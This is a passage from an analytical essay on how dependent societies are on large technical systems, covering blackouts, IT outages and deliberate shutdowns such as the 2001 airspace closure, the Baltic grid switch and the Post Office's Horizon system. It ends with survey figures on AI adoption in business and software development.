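Winner's other example, the energy crisis of 1973, was a shortage, not a complete stoppage. Arab producers cut their output that October and stopped shipping oil to the United States because it supported Israel. They lifted the embargo in March 1974. Oil still came from American wells and other countries, but there was less of it, and the world price roughly quadrupled. Places Journal's *The Twilight of Autopia* describes a photograph of dozens of cars queuing for petrol on Long Island and says the scene could have been anywhere in the country. Price controls probably made the queues worse by keeping petrol below its market price.

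Americans coped by using less oil. Congress lowered the speed limit to 55 miles an hour, and some states let motorists buy petrol only on alternate days. Road deaths fell by about a sixth in 1974, partly because people drove less and at lower speeds. The shortage also contributed to a deep recession, although economists still disagree about how much of it to blame on oil.

The embargo is a poor example of apraxia because a shortage of oil does not stop every car. Oil can be stored, and drivers can give up their least important journeys. A power grid, however, has to match supply and demand every second, so a shortage of a few per cent can bring down the whole system unless operators quickly cut off some customers. According to Places Journal, the oil crisis seemed to signal the end of a society built around the car, but Americans ignored the warning. They had been able to keep their cars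 by driving a little less.

### New York in 1977 and 2003

New York lost its power again in 1977 and 2003, which allows a comparison of how people in one city behaved during similar failures. The 1977 blackout began on the evening of 13 July, when lightning struck during a heatwave. Protective equipment malfunctioned, operators had poor information, and Consolidated Edison's system collapsed within 59 minutes. Corwin and Miles (1978), in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, remark that people would probably have called this sequence impossible if anyone had described it in advance, so nobody could have reliably listed the significant links beforehand.

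The blackout lasted 25 hours and affected 9 million people. Thousands of them looted shops or started fires. Officials recorded 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism, 1,037 fires and nearly 3,000 arrests. Two civilians died, and 436 police officers were injured.

Corwin and Miles estimated that the blackout cost at least $350 million. Their table lists about $56 million in direct costs, which come from the lack of electricity and include lost wages and spoiled food. It lists another $290 million in indirect costs, which come from how people respond. Looting and arson accounted for almost half of the total. The indirect costs also include $65 million that Consolidated Edison committed to new equipment, partly to prevent another blackout. Even without that sum, the indirect costs were far higher than the direct ones.

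New York had learned some lessons from the 1965 blackout. Subway dispatchers noticed surges on the line and told drivers to stop at the nearest station, so only two trains were between stations when the power failed. But several agencies found faults in the backup systems they had installed after 1965, and hospitals had trouble starting their generators.

The 2003 blackout covered a much larger area, with a population that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated at 50 million. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. CBC News' *Indepth* (2003) traces the failure to FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose lines had touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching its control room.

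All 11,600 of New York's traffic signals went out, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*, and volunteers worked alongside the police. There was little looting this time. The New York Sun's *Sea Change* reports 850 arrests, compared with 950 on an average summer day, and links about 250 of them to the blackout. Police departments elsewhere also recorded average or below-average crime, according to a review published by the Office of Justice Programs.

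It is hard to say why 1977 was so different. Baruch College points to unemployment and cuts in city services, although Corwin and Miles found looters of every income level. City Journal's *The NYPD's Blackout Success* credits the police for the calm in 2003, when they put up barriers along a Brooklyn shopping street as soon as somebody broke the first window. The 1977 blackout also began after dark, while the 2003 one began in the afternoon. Three blackouts are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that losing electricity doesn't by itself make a city riot.

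New York stayed calm during the 2003 blackout, but Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that about 90 more people died than normal. They used records from 1987 to 2005 to work out how many deaths to expect, allowing for the weather and the season. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent, though the figure for accidents is very uncertain, with a range from 28 to 287 per cent. The risk of death stayed high for the rest of the month, so the blackout had not merely killed people who would have died a few days later.

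The failure of other services probably contributed to these deaths. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that lifts stopped and buildings of more than six floors lost the pumps that supplied their drinking water. An old person on the fifteenth floor could be stuck without water in August. Nursing-home residents in Florida who lost power after Hurricane Irma had 24 per cent higher odds of dying within a week than those who didn't, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

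### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, and it is hard to identify a single significant link that failed. The problem was excessive voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure in the lines. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. But many of the Spanish generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused others to disconnect.

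The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, sets out the sequence of events. At 12:32:57 Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. It lost another 727 near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 across five provinces a second after that. Together these losses equalled about 8 per cent of Spain's load, which Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the main alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

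The grid's automatic defences activated but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers, which helps when there is too little generation. Here it was the wrong remedy, because voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Operators had equipment for lowering the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was still unconnected when the cascade began. They had disconnected some of it earlier that day, when oscillations in the grid made the voltage too low. The steps they took to calm those oscillations worked but also raised the voltage, an example of complexity in Perrow's sense.

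The failure was the first of its kind in Europe. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that the technology to prevent another already exists, and recommended better voltage control and closer coordination between the companies involved.

Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again by about 5 p.m. Operators had restored 99 per cent of Spanish demand by 7 a.m. the next day, a few hours after Portugal recovered. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports eight officially recorded deaths. Four resulted from fires or carbon monoxide, which are dangers when people use candles, heaters or generators indoors, so improvised fallbacks can also kill people.

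Konstantinoudis and Riou also compared deaths from all causes with the number expected without a blackout. They estimate that Spain had 167 excess deaths over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Many of these were women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Over a full week, the Spanish excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because some of the dead were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a similar excess of 147 deaths, with a range that included zero.

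If the central estimates are right, the 2025 blackout killed about 4 people per million in mainland Spain, compared with about 11 per million in New York in 2003. The Spanish blackout was shorter and came in mild weather. It would probably have killed more people in a hot August or a freezing January, even if engineers had restored power just as quickly.

### When computers fail

A digital failure can reach distant organisations without spreading from one to another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many that large organisations relied on. According to Quartz, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the update hit a quarter of the companies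 in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and that these included every airline on the list.

This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. When an airline's systems fail, passengers can normally try a rival, but that is little help if the rival uses the same security software.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start, so they could not receive the correction automatically. Airlines took three to five days to recover fully and hospital emergency departments went back to paper, according to an anonymous retrospective on the website uinat. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,000 flights, according to ChannelNews' *Fortune 500 Companies Lost Around A$8.21 Billion In CrowdStrike Outage*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost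 $5.4 billion (Gorelick, 2024). Its chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*.

The Amazon failure of October 2025 resembles medical apraxia more closely. Many companies rent computing from Amazon instead of running their own machines. Software finds Amazon's services by looking up their addresses in a directory. On the night of 19 October, two automated processes that maintained this directory interfered with each other and left the entry for an important database in Virginia blank. The database still worked, but neither customers nor Amazon's other services could find it. Messaging apps, banks and many other businesses lost service as a result.

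Amazon's engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual computers had accumulated more work than it could process. Full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range too wide to show much except that the loss was much smaller than the loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Most customers waited, because moving a business to another cloud provider takes far longer than a day unless the business has prepared for it.

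The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover lasted much longer. The company shut down its own systems at the start of September 2025 to contain the attack, and its factories stopped. It began restarting them gradually on 8 October, more than five weeks later. The company chose to turn the systems off, but it had no time to prepare, so the effects were those of a breakdown.

The stoppage cut off suppliers' income as well as the flow of parts. Suppliers had working factories and willing staff, but their main customer had stopped ordering, and some cut hours or laid people off. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the incident cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 British organisations. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers. Car buyers could wait or choose another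 make, but a small firm that made parts only for the company had nobody else to sell to. Winner was right that dependence is often one-sided, though here the sellers depended on one buyer.

### What people do in a disaster

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and their findings are mostly reassuring. E. L. Quarantelli, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, concluded that panic is rare. Neighbours and bystanders usually begin the rescue work before officials arrive, and people form new groups to do jobs that no existing organisation is doing. The American government sent a team from the centre to New York to study the 1965 blackout. During the blackout, residents directed traffic and workmen wired up a hospital generator, much as this research would predict.

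Kathleen Tierney, another sociologist of disasters, has argued that the belief that disasters make people panic can itself do harm. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news reports exaggerated the violence, and officials moved police from rescuing people to guarding property. Officials who expect chaos in a technical breakdown could do similar harm by withholding information or by sending people to guard shops instead of checking on the elderly.

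The looting in 1977 is an exception that the theory has to explain. Corwin and Miles suggest that a blackout can suspend ordinary rules about property and authority. Police normally depend on most people accepting those rules, and have to use force when people don't. It seems plausible that a community was more likely to keep to the rules if its members already trusted each other and the authorities, though this is much easier to say after a blackout than before one.

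The more serious objection is that people can improvise for hours or days but not for months. Batteries run down and generators need fuel, which was hard to get in both 1965 and 1977 because the pumps ran on electricity. Volunteers have to go back to their jobs, and patients can postpone treatment for only so long. Quarantelli himself distinguished disasters from catastrophes, in which most of a community's services fail together and neighbouring places are too badly hit to help. In every blackout described here, places outside the affected area still worked and could send power, food or repair crews.

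Puerto Rico offers the closest thing to a test of a breakdown lasting months. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and some households had no electricity for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in roughly the first five months. They could not say how many the loss of power caused, since the storm also damaged roads, homes and hospitals. Many neighbourhoods organised their own kitchens and repairs, and society did not collapse into general violence. But cooperation did not make up for the missing services, and the island also had some help from the mainland, though it was inadequate.

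### Which breakdowns fit Winner's description?

Whether a case counts as apraxia depends on the system in question. All four blackouts count if the system is the regional grid, but not if it is the whole society.

| Breakdown | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 blackout | The grid in much of the Northeast | Radio, Boston's subway, public order |
| 1973 embargo | No whole system | Most driving and industry, at a higher price |
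| 1977 blackout | New York's grid and, in places, public order | Some emergency services |
| 2003 blackout | The grid in parts of the United States and Canada | Public order |
| 2025 blackout | The grid in mainland Spain and Portugal | The rest of Europe's grid |
| CrowdStrike | Computers at many large organisations | Over 99 per cent of Windows machines |
| Amazon | Many services that relied on its Virginia centre | Services hosted elsewhere that did not depend on it |
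| Jaguar Land Rover | The company's factories and some suppliers' | Other carmakers |

Jaguar Land Rover is the clearest case of apraxia below the level of a whole society, because the company and some of its suppliers could not operate normally for weeks. The term also fits the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on Delta. It fits less well for organisations that could work on paper or repair their machines quickly, and it hardly fits the embargo.

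The length of a breakdown matters only relative to how long people can manage without the service. A fallback gives them more time only if it doesn't depend on the thing that has failed. In the 1965 blackout, Boston's subway could run without the failed grid, but the fuel pumps could not.

Winner's definition does not cover restarting, although the ability to restart often determines how long a breakdown lasts. Recovery was delayed because power stations needed power to restart, crashed computers needed a repair that they could not download, and Amazon's systems had to work through a backlog. Engineers can prepare for all three problems with an independent power source, a way to repair machines by hand, and a plan to bring users back in stages. Some of the damage in 1965 happened only because the machines stopped without the pumps they needed to slow down safely.

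## Have deeply embedded systems been switched off on purpose?

Governments and companies have deliberately switched off systems that millions of people relied on, sometimes with only minutes to prepare. This counts against the claim that stopping such systems is unthinkable. But most of these shutdowns were short or partial, and the one permanent removal came after years of building a replacement. The British Post Office still runs an accounting system that it first tried to replace more than a decade ago.

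### Closing American airspace in 2001

The United States handled about 40,000 scheduled departures a day in 2001, according to Flight International. On the morning of 11 September, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. At 9.26 Jane Garvey, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, barred all civilian aircraft in the country from taking off. A third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9.37, and within minutes the FAA told planes already in the air to land. This was the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

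Aircraft can't stop in midair, so shutting down air travel meant landing thousands of them at airports that weren't expecting them. Officials used measures from a 1971 plan for clearing the skies in a war, though they never formally invoked it. *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), in the aviation magazine AIN, found no publicly acknowledged field test of this plan or its predecessors since 1962. The FAA later told AIN that 4,546 aircraft were in the air when Garvey gave her order. Controllers landed them without an accident. Some flights from Europe no longer had enough fuel to turn back, and about 235 international flights landed in Canada, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*.

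Military aircraft kept flying, as did some police and medical flights. Other travellers had to drive, take a train, wait or cancel their trip. American airlines could fly again from 11 a.m. on 13 September, just over two days after the closure, but foreign airlines and most private pilots had to wait longer. On a normal weekday 1.6 million people flew, so the closure delayed or prevented roughly three million journeys.

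A week after the attacks, only 60 per cent of commercial flights had resumed, and AIN reported that all the airlines were cutting their schedules by at least 20 per cent. Continental Airlines blamed the closure when it announced up to 12,000 redundancies, a fifth of its workforce. The closure alone can't explain cuts on that scale, because two days is only about half a per cent of a year's flying. Many passengers were afraid to fly and would probably have stayed away even if the FAA had not closed the airspace.

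The FAA could stop a large technical system in a morning because its orders reached every controller and hardly anyone thought it was safer to keep flying. However, most people can postpone a trip for two days, so the closure is weak evidence of what a month without flights would do.

### Pausing part of a service

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis controlled by AI, switched off only its freeway service, where its cars had gone wrong. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said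 the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides in Arizona and Texas too, on the same day, although California has no power over freeways there. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A passenger who would have used the freeway could take a slower route or find a human driver.

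Pausing Waymo's freeway rides took a day, but deciding when it is safe to resume them will take much longer. Waymo gave no date for resuming them, and California will lift its ban only when the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. That condition is sensible because Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), but its cars drove into construction zones again. During the pause, Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel so it could work on the fault.

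The pause could also cause some harm. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, passengers who go back to human drivers face more danger. But the regulator was worried about construction workers, and an average over all roads can't show how safe the cars are around them.

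In October 2026 the owners of many websites had to decide within hours whether to close their sites. On 20 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, warned of two critical flaws that let a stranger take over a website's computer without logging in. They released the fixes the next day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update immediately and to consider going offline if they couldn't (Heaton, 2026, *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*).

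Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that hundreds of sites went offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among the sites affected. The affected sites included well-known ones but were a tiny share of all sites that use PHP. Visitors had to wait or look elsewhere, and the owners could reopen their sites once they had installed the fix.

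Closing a site protected it only from later attacks. Amazon found an attempted attack dated 17 October, three days before the public warning, so even a site that closed promptly could already have had an intruder. Nobody could have switched off PHP everywhere, because the language has maintainers but no central operator. Each site owner had to decide whether to close.

Waymo wanted to keep its driving software, and the website owners wanted to keep PHP. Both stopped to make repairs, which is probably the most common reason to switch a system off.

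### Japan without nuclear power

Japan gave up all its nuclear power, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. Most of the country's other reactors then closed one at a time, because the law required each to stop for an inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the authorities generally didn't let them restart. The last one closed in May 2012. The power companies had no warning of the accident, but they had about a year to prepare for the final closures.

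Japan's power companies replaced the nuclear power mainly by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, often in power stations they already had. Their customers also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15 per cent. The earthquake had knocked out power stations of several kinds, and the Tokyo area had rolling blackouts just afterwards, but the gradual shutdown of the remaining reactors did not black out the country.

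The switch cost Japan more than 3 trillion yen in extra fuel in 2013 alone, by the government's estimate, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

Higher electricity prices after the nuclear halt probably killed people. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that as prices rose, people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the halt had contributed to more deaths than the Fukushima accident. Their research brief for the Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank, attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and projects 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices exceed that combined total within four years only if the estimates also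 hold for parts of the country outside the study. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), reports the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

The comparison is not a good test of the decision, because the evacuation had already happened and keeping the other reactors running could not have saved anyone who died in it. A better test would count the people a later accident might have killed, but nobody can observe that number. A study of prices also leaves out other harms, such as the air pollution from burning more coal and oil. Even without nuclear power, the government might have prevented some of the deaths linked to higher prices, for instance by paying more of old people's heating bills.

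The shutdown harmed people through their electricity bills, and economists took years to detect the harm. Anyone who expected apraxia would have been watching for blackouts and might have thought the shutdown harmless when none came. The harm from a planned switch-off can therefore be hard to see, as it was in the blackouts in New York and Spain, where most of the deaths were visible only in statistics.

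Japan later reversed the shutdown. It restarted two reactors in July 2012 because officials feared a summer power shortage around Osaka. By September 2013 it again had none running, and in August 2015 it began restarting reactors for good. More than a dozen were back in operation by 2026.

### How the Baltic states left the Russian grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania inherited a power grid built by the Soviet Union, and operators in Russia continued to control its frequency. The current in a European grid alternates 50 times a second, and operators have to correct it continually to keep all the generators in step. The Baltic states had stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022, so when they left the grid in 2025 they lost almost none of their supply, but they did lose the frequency control that all of it depended on.

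Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took about 18 years to leave the Russian electricity grid. They renewed their agreement with Russia and Belarus in 2001, but confirmed in 2007 that they wanted to join the continental European grid instead, according to the NATO Energy Security Centre of Excellence's *BRELL Desynchronisation Assessment* (2025). They reached a formal agreement with the European Union in 2019. The Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* (2025) mentions dozens of projects in four countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Baltic Electricity Grid* (2024) records that the three governments gave formal notice on 16 July 2024. They left almost seven months later.

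On 8 February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected their power grids from those of Russia and Belarus and ran them independently for about a day as a test. They joined the European grid through Poland at 2.05 p.m. the next day, according to ENTSO-E (2025). There were no blackouts, which FREE Policy Briefs (2025) attributes to years of careful planning. The Council of the EU (2025) describes the disconnection as permanent.

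The programme cost €1.6 billion, or about €260 for every inhabitant of the three Baltic states, and the European Union paid about three quarters of it. PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that people had questioned the programme over the years because it was so expensive and technically difficult. Their doubts were reasonable, since the old arrangement worked on most days and Russia might never have used it as a weapon.

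Ukraine had to leave the same system in much worse conditions. It had been preparing since 2017 and disconnected in February 2022 for what was supposed to be a short test. Russia invaded a few hours later. Ukraine did not reconnect to the Russian system and joined the European grid within three weeks, far ahead of schedule. It could not have done this so quickly without the previous five years of work, so preparation can help even when the switch-off doesn't happen on the planned date.

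### Why the Post Office still runs Horizon

The strongest case for Winner's pessimism is Horizon, the system the British Post Office uses for counter services and branch accounts. The Post Office signed the contract in July 1999 with a company now owned by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster. It prosecuted many subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015.

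Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?* notes that the magazine first reported faults in the Post Office's Horizon system in 2009, and that subpostmasters proved in court ten years later that Horizon's errors caused shortfalls. A public inquiry has since found that the scandal affected at least 10,000 people and that there was a "real possibility" that it led to 13 suicides. At the start of 2026, Horizon was still producing discrepancies in branch accounts.

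In 2016 the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, said that changing Horizon would carry "considerable risk". His concern was reasonable. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a procurement notice, describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. It uses outdated versions of programming languages and is built as a single block, so it is hard to change one part without disturbing the rest. Branches got through several hours without a connection to Horizon one morning in 2018, but they couldn't have managed for months.

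The Post Office tried and failed to replace Fujitsu between 2013 and 2016, according to Computer Weekly. It then tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider, but gave up when it met technical problems it could not afford to solve, according to its *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*. Meanwhile, it was building its own replacement for Horizon. Government reviewers rated that project "currently unachievable" after its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion and it fell as much as five years behind, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*.

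The University of Birmingham's *Why money isn't enough to solve the problem of the Post Office* (2024) blames the attempt to replace all of Horizon at once. It argues that the Post Office did too little to understand the system's complexity or break it into manageable pieces, and that a like-for-like replacement risked recreating the old problems. This seems right but incomplete, because gradual replacement is also difficult when the old system has so few parts that can be separated cleanly.

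Poor planning made it even harder for the Post Office to replace Fujitsu. In a July 2024 letter published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Fujitsu complained that the Post Office was concentrating on an extension and had done little to plan its exit. Fujitsu was not a neutral witness, but the dates support its complaint. The Post Office didn't start looking for another company to run Horizon until the summer of 2025, less than a year before the contract was due to expire. In November it announced a further year with Fujitsu, for £41 million, and said it was technically impossible to change contractor in time.

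That explanation was probably true, but the Post Office had a strong motive to give it, because the rules allowed it to extend the contract without a competition only if it could not change contractor for economic or technical reasons. It claimed that nobody else could take over Horizon by 31 March 2026, not that nobody else ever could, and this was largely because the Post Office had started so late.

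Six months later, in May 2026, the Post Office chose the consulting firm Accenture to take over Horizon and help build its successor, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. The handover from Fujitsu, due in summer 2027, will change the supplier but leave the software running. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office says it will introduce the new system in phases and is still working out the timetable. According to Computer Weekly, Horizon might last until 2033.

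The Post Office could have prevented the worst of the harm without changing the Horizon software, because people went to prison only after somebody treated its wrong figures as proof of theft. It could have stopped prosecuting people and demanding disputed sums at any time, and branches would have stayed open. It eventually did stop the prosecutions while Horizon kept running, so even if Horizon was impossible to replace, the Post Office did not have to keep trusting its figures.

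### The selection problem

These cases could easily give too optimistic a picture, because people mostly switch off the systems that are easy to switch off. Suppose a country has 100 deeply embedded systems and could safely stop only 30 of them. If its officials can tell which 30, they will try to stop only those and succeed every time. A researcher who collected all the attempts would find no failures, even though the country could not safely stop the other 70 systems.

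Selection is less of a problem when an outside event forced the decision. Ease of stopping wasn't why the FAA halted air travel or why Japan shut down its reactors, so these cases are better evidence than the Baltic one, where the governments could wait until they were ready. Some selection remains, because a government that can reverse a shutdown as soon as it causes harm will seldom let it become disastrous. Japan restarted two reactors when it feared a shortage, and would presumably have restarted more if it had run short of fuel.

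Governments sometimes misjudge what they can stop. In 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser, hoping to make its farming organic. Farmers had very little notice and nowhere near enough organic fertiliser as a replacement, so the ban affected them much like a breakdown in supply. The government lifted the ban within seven months, but the rice harvest fell sharply and the country had to import rice.

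There is also a bias in the other direction, because successful retirements are often too dull to attract attention, while failed replacements such as Horizon produce inquiries, lawsuits and television dramas. Many countries, for example, have switched off analogue television after giving viewers years to buy digital equipment, but few people would now mention it in an argument about apraxia.

Whether a system seems impossible to switch off also depends on when it is judged. In 2015 the Baltic states had wanted to leave the Russian grid for eight years and were still on it, so their connection would have looked like a system that nobody could dismantle. Horizon may be in the same position now. Its survival until 2026 shows that replacing it is slow and expensive, but if the new system works, Horizon can later be counted among the successes.

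These cases are too few and too unevenly selected to support a success rate. They can disprove the claim that no deeply embedded system can ever be switched off on purpose. An operator can't use them to determine whether a particular system can be switched off, but they do suggest what to look for.

### What made stopping possible

| System | What stopped | Warning | Substitute | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
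| American airspace | Almost all civil flights | Minutes | Cars, trains, waiting; Canadian airports for some arrivals | About 3 million disrupted journeys and lost airline income | Partial after two days |
| Japan's reactors | Over a quarter of electricity | None for the accident, about a year for the last closures | Imported fuel, lower use | Over 3 trillion yen in 2013; extra deaths in cold weather | Partial, mainly from 2015 |
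| Baltic link to Russia | Outside control of frequency, almost no electricity | Seven months' notice after years of work | European grid | €1.6 billion | None |
| Waymo on freeways | Rides in five of 13 areas | Less than a day | City streets, human drivers | Slower or lost rides | No date by mid-November 2026 |
| Websites using PHP | Hundreds of sites | Hours | Other sites, waiting | Lost visits and staff time | After repairs |

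When people had only minutes or hours to act, they shut systems down briefly or only in part. The Baltic states took years to remove something essential permanently. Japan managed a large, long shutdown that it hadn't planned, but it was lucky that its reactors closed in stages. If they had all closed on one day, some regions would probably have had serious power shortages before the extra fuel arrived.

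Much of the spare capacity that helped existed for other reasons. Japan had not kept its old oil-fired power stations to prepare for giving up nuclear power, and Canada had not built its airports to receive diverted American flights. Encouragingly, a system may therefore have a fallback that its operators have never listed. But a manager who doesn't know that an old power station serves as a fallback may close it to save money.

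Somebody must also have both the authority to order a stop and the knowledge to carry it out. The FAA had both, as does Waymo, which operates its own cars. The Post Office had the authority, but much of the knowledge was at Fujitsu, and it warned that a change of contractor might not transfer all of it. An organisation that rents a system can also depend on its supplier's knowledge, even when its contract lets it leave at any time. The Pentagon was also using another organisation's product when it ordered its forces to remove Anthropic's Claude.

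None of these stoppages permanently ended a function that people depended on. Americans were flying again within days, and Japan and the Baltic states switched to other ways of running their power grids. These cases fit Winner's view that people discard components but rarely give up functions, although his word "unthinkable" is too strong for switching off the components.

The people who could order a stop also had different incentives. The FAA would have had to answer for another hijacked plane, Waymo for an injured construction worker, and the owner of a website for stolen data. Horizon's errors mainly harmed subpostmasters, who could not switch it off. The Post Office could treat the shortfalls as money the subpostmasters owed. While it was prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures, admitting that the system was unreliable enough to need replacing would have damaged its own cases.

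## How much do software, logistics and services already depend on AI?

Horizon has been in British post offices for about 25 years, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, and people have had just four years to arrange their work around such models. An outage of a few hours stops some customer-service systems and slows programming and office work, but none is known to have stopped a whole industry. The effects of an outage lasting several months are harder to predict, because there has been no comparable test and people may be losing the skills they would need to work without the models.

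When AI models are switched off, some work stops at once, some only slows down, and some may be work that people can no longer do by hand. A shop's website keeps taking orders even if AI wrote all its code, because the finished code runs without the model. But if an AI agent answers customers' questions on the site, the answers stop as soon as the model does. The shop's programmers can still repair the site without AI, though more slowly, unless they never understood the code well enough.

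### What the adoption figures measure

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses used AI, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that draws on the same survey, puts the share at 18 per cent of firms around the start of the year, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. It means about a third of employees work for a firm that uses AI somewhere, though many of them may never use it themselves.

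Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people surveyed in November 2025 said they used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for work. Part of the gap is probably due to employees who use chatbots without their employers knowing or thinking it worth reporting. Those employers would struggle to list what would stop if the chatbots disappeared.

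In the European Union, 20 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8 per cent of businesses did, while 8.8 per cent used AI to generate written or spoken language.

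AI adoption has grown quickly, but a change in the Census Bureau's survey question makes growth in the United States look faster than it was. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI only in its accounts department might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, about 10 per cent of firms reported using AI in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

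These figures measure use, not dependence. A plumber who used a chatbot last week to write an advertisement counts as a user, and so does a bank where an AI agent runs the telephone line. The Minneapolis Fed describes business use as still largely experimental, and a firm can usually end an experiment easily. That description may already be out of date for some firms, though, because the models have become much more capable since the survey.

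### Software written by AI

AI has gone furthest in software. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The figure measures Claude's share of the code, so it doesn't show how much useful software the company would have produced without Claude.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the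 developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

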